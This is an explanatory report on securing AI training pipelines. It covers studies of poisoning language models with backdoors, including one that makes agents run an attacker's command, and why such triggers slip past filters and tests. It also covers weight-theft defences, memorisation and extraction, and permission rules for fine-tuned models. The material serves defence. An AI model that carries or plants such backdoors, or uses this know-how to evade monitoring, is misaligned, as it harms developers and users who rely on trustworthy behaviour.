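In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported experiments that contradicted the view that large models are fairly safe from data poisoning. That view came from describing poisoning mainly by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controlled, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

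In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models for each combination of settings. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

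Inserting 250 documents reliably created the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 documents did not in any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes did not change the pattern. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the attack's success.

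Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also believes that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the dataset, rather than producing enough of it.

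Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how difficult it is to poison training data through comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages and simulated the remaining steps without posting on real sites. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance of success per page. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting but acknowledge that some sites may block such posts in ways their method could not detect.

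Later training removes some planted behaviours better than others. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in their models. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, then favoured the company 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, that increase fell to 2.6 points. The larger models generally kept less of the preference than the smaller ones.

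Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens and then used clean data to train the models as agents. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights. The two studies' results may differ because ordinary conversations can correct a general preference but rarely contain a trigger.

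The 92.7% result required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger in a single training run, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights, before they are trained as assistants, and is therefore not a general threshold.

The result also provides little evidence about attempts to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how general performance falls as the share of corrupted text rises. A model's sensitivity to this kind of damage depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

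### Recording sources and fixing the dataset

NSA and its partners recommend recording the provenance of training data, meaning where each record came from and what happened to it afterwards. If a source later proves hostile, the developer can find its records and the models trained on them. But provenance does not show that the content is true, and it often identifies a website rather than an author. A stranger's comment on a respected newspaper's site may appear in the dataset as text from the newspaper. Graf and colleagues therefore propose separating comments from the main text, so that developers can exclude them or filter them more strictly.

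A snapshot is a fixed copy of the dataset made before training. The developer computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and the training job checks the hash before starting. NSA and its partners advise stopping the run and auditing the database if the database's certificate fails the check. The hash check detects changes made after the snapshot, but it can't detect records that were already bad, because the hash was computed with those records included.

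Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that consist of links. The content behind a link can change after the curator has inspected it, such as when a domain expires and someone else buys it. According to NSA and its partners, an attacker could spend as little as $60 to control enough content to poison one such dataset. If the curator publishes a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the items later can discard those that have changed.

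Pages collected directly by a crawler have no approved original to compare them with, and legitimate pages change all the time. Even a site with vigilant editors can be vulnerable just before a scheduled snapshot, because the snapshot may capture a bad edit before anyone reverses it. The agencies report an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest varying the order in which the site copies its pages, or freezing edits until editors have reviewed them.

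An append-only store saves each change as a new entry and keeps the old version. An intruder therefore cannot quietly rewrite existing records, and an investigator can reconstruct what any training run read. The store does not stop someone with write permission from adding bad records. It also makes deletion awkward, and the agencies accept that organisations may sometimes need to remove old material.

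### Reviewing changes and filtering records

NSA and its partners want the person who makes a change to sign it digitally. A developer can also require a second person to approve it, which works well for a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples because two people can read them all. This kind of review does not scale to web data. If the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset averaged 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, there would be about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and might not recognise it.

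Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, which have to be very accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. If 5,000 of an attacker's documents reach the filter and it removes 95% of them, 250 remain. The filter would have to remove 98% to leave only 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the 2025 experiments. A stricter filter also discards more good text. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of 155 million documents would discard about 1.5 million.

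The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that many defences proposed by researchers might be imperfect or untested outside research. Recent evidence on filters supports this warning. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Of the service's code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Even so, 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The pipeline checked the form of the code but not whether it was correct.

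Some of this output has reached public collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset for training language models. Unwanted material can therefore get through, but these counts are not evidence that it has changed any model's behaviour.

Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning. The May 2025 guidance suggests outnumbering the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, if there are only a few. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked even when clean data greatly outnumbered them. Their language-switching test suggests that clean data may help more when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed.

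NSA and its partners suggest accepting a crawled item only if it appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to control many sites. This could work for common facts and popular images. Applied strictly, it would also remove a specialist's article on a rare disease if the article appeared on only one site, and developers want a general-purpose model to know about rare things. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

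### User feedback and models from elsewhere

User feedback needs separate handling because customers write it continuously and developers may use it in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. The application that collects it should write to a separate store that the training job cannot read until someone has reviewed the new records. OWASP recommends keeping every version of feedback datasets and giving different people the roles of author, reviewer and deployer. Limiting how many records each account can contribute stops one customer from flooding the store, but 13 accounts could still supply 260 records if the limit were 20 each.

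Before accepting a batch, the developer can train one model with it and one without, then compare them. This should reveal a broad decline in quality but will probably miss a backdoor, because testers don't know the trigger. On standard tests after the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, and the clean model scored 58.3%. Monitoring the model in use can also miss a backdoor, because the abrupt change in performance that the NSA and its partners treat as a sign of attack doesn't occur until someone uses the trigger.

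Many organisations fine-tune a model that another company trained on web data and never collect such data themselves. The agencies advise them to ask the provider to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. This certification covers only known compromises, so a provider could truthfully sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

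## Protecting weights, checkpoints and other model files

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently.

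### Files that need their own rights

A training run produces or depends on several kinds of file. Each kind needs its own column in the access matrix, because different kinds are used by different jobs and cause different harm if misused.

| File | What it contains | Who needs to read it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The approved model | Programs that release or run the model | Theft of the whole model |
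| Checkpoints | Weights saved during training | The training job and whatever tests them | A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the final model, and old ones are easy to forget |
| Optimiser state | Running averages that help set the size of each weight's next shift | The training job, when it resumes a run | Tampering changes how training continues |
| Adapters | Small sets of added weights for a particular task | The program that attaches them | They are quick to copy and may have learned from very sensitive data |
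| Evaluation sets | Test questions and answers | The evaluation job | A developer who sees them can train the model to pass them |
| Configuration | The model's layout and the settings of the run | Training and deployment jobs | A changed setting can switch off a safeguard |
| Training code | The instructions for the run | The training job and its engineers | Anyone who can edit it can use the job's rights |

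The optimiser state can be larger than the model. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, often at four bytes each. A model with one trillion weights would have 8 terabytes of optimiser state, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights at two bytes each. The company needs the saved optimiser state only to resume training, and can delete it once training has ended for good.

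A model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, and RAND notes that someone who steals the weights might be able to infer the architecture from their structure.

### Reading the weights and querying the model

Permission to query a model lets a person send it inputs and receive its outputs, while permission to read its weights lets them copy the file and run the model elsewhere. The developer can log queries, refuse some of them and close accounts, but cannot control a copy on someone else's machine. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that once people have the weights, they can bypass the safeguards, which become "effectively meaningless". He is discussing models whose developers publish the weights,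 but theft of the weights has the same effect.

Leaked query access is easier to repair than leaked weights, because the developer can shut out unauthorised users but cannot stop them from running a copied model. In 2026, a contractor's employee reportedly got into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and shared the access with colleagues. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from the naming formats of earlier models. They reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out.

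Permission to query a model still carries some risk to its weights. An attacker can try to work out the weights from the model's answers (model extraction) or use the answers to train an imitation (distillation). RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can send queries and watching for unusual volumes across accounts. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that it was very uncertain whether such attacks were feasible.

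In the earlier six-job pipeline, four jobs could read a usable model. The company could add an internal service that loads a checkpoint and answers queries to it, and allow the evaluation job only to query that service. Four programs would still read the weights, but they would no longer include the evaluation code, which many people may edit.

Most researchers can work with a model through a service. RAND describes two functions that would support fine-tuning. One runs inputs forward through the model and returns the last layer's results. The other passes the error signal at that layer backwards through the model. Trusted researchers could call both without opening the weights file.

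The security team has to check such functions for indirect ways to copy the model. If a function returns one weight per call, a program can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function they choose, because the loss (the number that measures the model's error) can be made to reveal the weights.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, have the strongest case for read access because much of their popular software is designed to load the complete weights. Some debugging tools are too.

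### How RAND orders the defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They include guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts judged how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

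| Level | The strongest attack it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Access lists, access logs and basic encryption |
| SL2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Storage on servers only, managed encryption keys and searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | A few central stores, restricted interfaces and approval by two people |
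| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Separate storage machines, outbound limits built into hardware and encryption during use |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading experts with years, $1 billion and a state's resources | A completely isolated network and supervision of everyone who enters |

The levels are useful because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its model to a bribed administrator. SL1 already includes least privilege, but only as a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. SL2 does not try to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

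These are expert estimates, not trial results. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

One of the 38 attack vectors is finding another, less protected copy of the weights. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers, and the company must search for the copies and check that each meets its rules. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed stores, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Central storage also makes the other controls practical, since a company can log access only to copies it knows about.

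RAND suggests separate limits for three kinds of access at SL3. Up to 100 people could run any code on the weights in an environment that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device. Only 20 could copy the weights. None of these rights would be permanent, and no outside service would have access.

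Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Headcount alone is a poor measure of risk, because 20 people who can each copy the file at will are probably a greater danger than 100 who can take data out only very slowly. This is a good reason to set separate limits on how many people have access and how quickly they can take data out.

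### Requiring approval from two people

Two-person approval applies separation of privilege to the weights. In Anthropic's version, an employee who needs access identifies themselves with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve each request at the time it is made, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account therefore cannot use it alone to open the weights. Each request also creates a record that investigators can compare with what the employee then did.

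RAND applies the same idea to changes in security code, which could otherwise remove the approval step. It stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule with an emergency override or by editing the files directly. Someone who has taken over two employees' computers could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice and block the change.

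### Limiting outbound data

A cap on outbound data can give the security team weeks to notice the theft of a large model, if someone is watching the traffic. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. Copying it would take about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second.

This defence is weaker for smaller models and compressed copies. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, and RAND reports that versions with four bits per weight still perform decently. Many large models also consist of separate experts, and a thief who copied only some of them might still gain dangerous capabilities.

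| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| The same weights at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 35 hours |
| Eight billion weights at four bits each | 4 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
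| An adapter of 100 million weights at two bytes each | 200 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |

Someone could copy a small file, such as an adapter fine-tuned on salary records, out of the company before anyone had read the alert. The company therefore has to rely on limiting who can read small files.

For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests keeping total output below, say, 1% of the model's size per year, or 20 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. These examples are hard to reconcile, because 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, more than the entire four-bit copy. A company would need to enforce the total as well as the individual quotas. RAND also advises setting limits as though the weights took up no more than a tenth of their actual size, to allow for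 compression and partial copies. That would lower the yearly total to 2 gigabytes.

At SL4, the limit covers every connection out of the protected site, and hardware such as low-capacity cables enforces it. RAND suggests 5% of the model's size per year as a possible ceiling but says the figure needs more research. For the 2-terabyte model, that is about 3.2 kilobytes per second, or roughly 800 tokens per second at four bytes per token. This would serve about 26 users at once if each received 30 tokens per second. A developer could open more sites, but each would hold another copy of the weights. The ceiling therefore suits a research site much better than a popular commercial service, which may help explain why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits.

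### Keeping weights encrypted during use

A company can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator who controls the machine might then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing protects against this by keeping the decrypted weights in a sealed area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. In a typical design, the hardware measures the program loaded into the sealed area and signs the result. The key to the weights becomes available only if the measurement matches that of an approved program.

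RAND sets three conditions for using this method to protect weights. The sealed area must resist physical attacks. It must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. It must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Without the last condition, an engineer could load a program that prints the weights.

The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND said it was not yet ready for production. The versions then available for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, did not protect against physical attacks. Confidential computing also moves trust to whoever approves the code, so changes to the list of approved programs should also need two people's approval.

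### Signed files and formats that cannot run code

Encryption and output limits protect a model from theft but do not show whether someone has altered it. Comparing the model's current fingerprint with a recorded one can detect a change, unless the attacker can also edit the recorded fingerprint.

A digital signature prevents an attacker from changing a model's files undetected. The release job lists the files, including the configuration, with the fingerprint of each, and signs the list with a private key that no other job can use. Before loading the model, the deployment job checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. If an attacker changes a weight or a setting, the file no longer matches its listed fingerprint, and the attacker cannot sign a new list without the private key.

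The signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. An attacker might swap in an old version that has a known fault, because its signature is still valid. The deployment job therefore needs to check the version number against a list of versions currently in use.

Some model files can also run code when a program opens them. The usual example is Python's built-in pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that delete files or open a network connection. The code runs with the rights of the job that loads the file, so an attacker who can write to a store of pickle files can gain the rights of every job that reads from it. IBM's X-Force Red team replaced a model file to do this in one of the attacks described earlier.

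Safetensors, a format designed for weights, stores only data, so a file cannot carry code that runs when it is loaded. The file begins with the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. A company can require this format for its registry and convert older files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. The loading program could still contain a bug, and some published models come with separate code that users must run. The company should review that code as it would any other software from an unknown source.

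### What frontier developers report using

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and published an unusually detailed account of its security controls. It applied the standard as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval, limits on outbound data and a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs.

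Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and gave no rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. It expected the limits to become strict enough over time that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

The same account describes signatures on changes to sensitive code and on the software that Anthropic builds. These signatures help show where a program came from, but they do not cover the weights. RAND recommends the build-signing framework that Anthropic uses, but cautions that the framework cannot rule out malicious source code.

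ASL-3 covers less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic excludes state-sponsored groups that target it specifically, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, who include any employee who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval should make theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 will stop them. Insiders are a central threat in RAND's SL3.

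Anthropic has since changed its policy. Anthropic says the original version promised stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, once models passed certain capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with notes on the ASL levels in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that structure. The May 2025 list is therefore good evidence of the protections Anthropic had in place by then, but weaker evidence of how it protects its newest models.

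According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. The paper expresses hope that those companies will also adopt the roadmaps and risk reports, but also concern that some will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risks, so having one does not prove that any particular control is working.

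### Know-how that file permissions cannot contain

Even if a company fully protected its weights, it could still lose the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), examines how to protect techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It adapts the 2024 method and lists 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels (ISLs). Six of the vectors are new, including listening in on employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation.

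File permissions protect insights poorly because the same insight exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in a design document and in its writers' memories, so an engineer who loses access to the repository can still know the recipe. Some of the most valuable ideas also fit in a few sentences, so limiting outbound data does not protect them. Participants in the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which most current language models depend, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

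Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal, with code names and technical access controls, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These measures all apply the need-to-know principle, and they work better if they are in place before someone learns a secret.

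An AI coding assistant with access to the whole code base could undo the separation between compartments by showing an engineer a technique from one they aren't authorized to enter. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, but a local assistant also needs limits on what it can read.

Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data, engineers and a lot of computing power, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a company that wants to protect its methods also has to protect its weights.

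### The cost to research

Some of these controls take little staff time. If 30 researchers each request access to the weights twice a week, and each request takes 20 minutes of staff time, the total is 20 hours a week, or about half of one full-time job. That is a small expense for protecting a model that cost $100 million to train. Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that its stricter code reviews have not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes.

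Delays are more disruptive when they interrupt a sequence of work. Under the 24-hour rule at SL4, a researcher who needs five changes to the interface code, each depending on the result of the last, would wait at least five days. RAND also expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict SL4 review because it relies on so much outside code. The company would then have to secure that software or write its own.

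Compartments could slow research even more, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be only a small burden and ISL3 to be noticeable. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works, with travel restrictions and, at the highest level, living quarters on site. Their experts generally agreed that strong security is necessary and a heavy burden, but disagreed about when that burden was justified.

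A developer can make access controls less disruptive by matching them to the work people do. People who only query a model have little need to read its weights. Interpretability researchers need that access much more, but they can develop their methods on smaller models that need less protection, and apply for access to the largest one when they have a specific question. Some behaviour may appear only in the largest model, so a few of these researchers will still need to study its weights directly.

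## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted data

People who query a model can learn what is in its training data, even if no one can copy its weights. In the earlier example, Bob could learn the pay policy this way without opening the personnel folder. A company therefore has to decide who may query each model, which it can work out from the access control lists (ACLs) on the training documents.

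### Why file permissions end at training

A file system checks permissions when a program opens a file. The training job passes this check when it reads the documents, but information from them goes into the weights, a new file with its own access control list. The weights contain no record of which document that information came from.

An administrator also cannot restrict access to just the part of the model learned from salary records, because any training record can affect any weight. Each batch changes the weights *w* to *w* − *η* · *g*(*w*, batch), where *g* is the direction that would increase the error and *η* is a small step size. Because *g* depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch, a salary record in the first batch slightly changes every later step, including steps that use only public documents.

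### What models memorise

A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. As Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), researchers normally count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long. A model can produce shorter phrases by chance.

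Cooper describes earlier work in which researchers extracted a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of more than 300 pages, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. However, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise only between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data.

Safety training can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. When given summaries of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced passages word for word, the longest over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The text probably came from the models' original training, because fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's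 novels brought out passages by unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages.

Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejects this figure because it counts matches as short as five words, and because the summaries may have given away some of the wording. The paper's own data support the objection about short matches. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine, and they are enough to matter for access control. A company that questions a chat model and gets only refusals cannot conclude that the model holds nothing restricted. It should also treat permission to fine-tune a model as a stronger right than permission to query it.

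Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing how readily a model produces its training text with how readily it produces similar text it has never seen. On ten-token passages from Wikipedia, the largest OLMo 2 model completed unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. On books, the comparison could identify memorised passages that Llama 3.1 70B would produce only about once in 10²⁷ attempts, too rarely for any attacker to find them by sampling. Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

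Company files carry an extra risk because the same details appear in many documents. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave four small models the text that came before each detail and checked whether the models produced the detail. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details repeated five times and 94.7% of those repeated 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed 7.7% at 20 repetitions and 61.7% at 50. A company therefore cannot assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another.

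All these experiments test for copied text, but an employee can learn the pay policy without seeing its exact wording. A filter that searches answers for card numbers or known sentences will miss a paraphrase. Bhatt and colleagues add that such a filter cannot determine whether an answer came from documents the user is not allowed to read. Removing names before training does not guarantee that they stay secret either. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that attackers can often reconstruct them from the surrounding text.

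### Non-interference

Non-interference is a stricter standard that covers both copying and paraphrase. It means that data a user is not allowed to see has no effect on what that user receives. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea for ordinary programs in a 1982 paper, and Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues adapted it to trained models in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023).

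They divide the training data *D* into domains *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ, where a domain is a set of records that share the same access permissions. A user's access policy *a* is the set of domains that the user may read. Two datasets *D* and *D*′ match for this user, written *D* =ₐ *D*′, if they contain the same records in every domain in *a*. They may differ in any way elsewhere. Let *M*(*D*, *a*, *x*) be the probabilities of all possible answers when a model trained on *D* receives the question *x* from this user. The model satisfies non-interference for the policy *a* if, for all *D*, *D*′ and *x*:

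*D* =ₐ *D*′ ⟹ *M*(*D*, *a*, *x*) = *M*(*D*′, *a*, *x*)

For example, suppose a company trains two models identically, except that the finance documents show a profit in one model's training data and a loss in the other's. An engineer without access to those documents asks both models the same question. Under non-interference, every possible answer has the same probability from both models, so the engineer cannot learn from the wording, tone or length of the answer whether the company made a profit or a loss.

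An ordinary model trained on pooled data fails this test if changing one restricted record moves the probability of an answer from 40% to 40.1%. Non-interference still allows the model to repeat the profit if someone has also written it in a memo that the engineer may read.

### Microsoft's rule for fine-tuned models

Bhatt and colleagues propose a simple way to meet this standard. A company that fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents may give the fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in the set. The model's ACL is therefore the intersection of the documents' ACLs.

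This rule satisfies non-interference. Let *S* be the set of domains used for fine-tuning. The rule admits a user only if the user's policy *a* contains *S*, so for an admitted user, two datasets that match on every domain in *a* also match on every domain in *S*. The training job then receives identical documents, and with the same settings and random choices it produces an identical model, which gives identical answers. A user whose policy does not contain *S* receives a refusal regardless of the documents' contents.

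The argument holds only if restricted data does not enter by another route. If engineers train on open documents but choose the checkpoint that scores best on restricted finance documents, the choice depends on those documents. The people or programs that select settings therefore need to follow the same rule as the training job.

The rule is sufficient for non-interference but not necessary. A modular model, which switches parts of itself on or off according to the user's permissions, can also achieve non-interference. An advantage of Bhatt and colleagues' version is that an auditor can check it by comparing lists, without knowing how the model works.

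The drawback of restricting a model to people who may read all of its training documents is that adding a document can never lengthen the list of permitted users and will often shorten it. A model trained on enough documents may have no permitted users.

### Finding the largest permitted block

Bhatt and colleagues represent the choice as a graph, with users on one side and documents on the other. A line joins a user to a document if the document's ACL includes that user. A combination of users and documents is safe if every user in it has a line to every document in it, which mathematicians call a biclique. The company can train the model on those documents and give it to those users.

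If the administrator has already decided who should use the model, finding the documents to train it on is easy. A program reads the ACLs once and keeps each document that everyone in the chosen group may open.

The problem is difficult when nobody has chosen the group. One reasonable aim is to find the block with the largest number of users multiplied by documents. With 100 users there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible groups, too many to check one by one. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that this problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. More efficient search programs can find the best block, but they become slow when most users can open most documents, as often happens in companies.

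Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own files, uses a shortcut:

1. Take one of the different ACLs in the collection as a candidate group of users.
2. Find every document that the whole group may open.
3. Add any other users who may open all those documents.
4. Discard the block if it has too few users or documents.
5. Repeat for every other ACL, then choose the block with the most lines.

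The shortcut always finds the best block if that block's users are exactly the ACL of some document. This is likely in a company where a few groups control access to most files, but the shortcut can fail when groups overlap. Suppose 10 designers and 30 managers may open 100 design documents, while the same managers and 10 lawyers may open 100 legal documents. The best block contains the managers and all 200 documents, with 6,000 lines. No document has an ACL containing only the managers, so the shortcut never tests them as a group and returns a block of 40 people and 100 documents, with 4,000 lines.

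### An example with 100 employees

A hypothetical company has 40 engineers, 30 sales staff, 20 finance staff and 10 executives. It has 1,000 documents that everyone may open. It also has 5,000 engineering documents, 2,000 sales documents and 1,000 finance documents, which only the relevant team and the executives may open.

| Training documents | Number of documents | Permitted users | User–document pairs |
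|---|---|---|---|
| Open documents only | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Open and engineering | 6,000 | 50 | 300,000 |
| Open and sales | 3,000 | 40 | 120,000 |
| Open and finance | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 |
| Everything | 9,000 | 10 | 90,000 |

The shortcut starts from the four different ACLs and produces the first four rows. It leaves out the block for training on everything, because no document is open to the executives alone, but that block would not have been selected anyway. The selected model is trained on open and engineering documents, so all the sales and finance staff, half the company, have no model to use.

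The administrator can change the result by setting a minimum number of users. With a minimum of 60, only the model trained on the open documents qualifies. Everyone can use it, but its training data covers just 11% of the company's documents. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to important users or documents, which makes sense because 5,000 old engineering tickets may be worth less than 100 good sales proposals.

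A company that can afford several models does not have to choose just one block. Three team models, each trained on the open documents and one team's documents, would give every employee a model to use, and a fourth trained on all the documents would serve the executives. Tiwari and colleagues point out that *m* domains could require up to 2ᵐ models, one for each possible policy. This company has four domains but needs four models rather than 16, because its staff have only four different sets of permissions. Where people work on many overlapping projects, almost every employee may have a different set, and the number of models could approach the number of employees.

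### Keeping the model's permissions up to date

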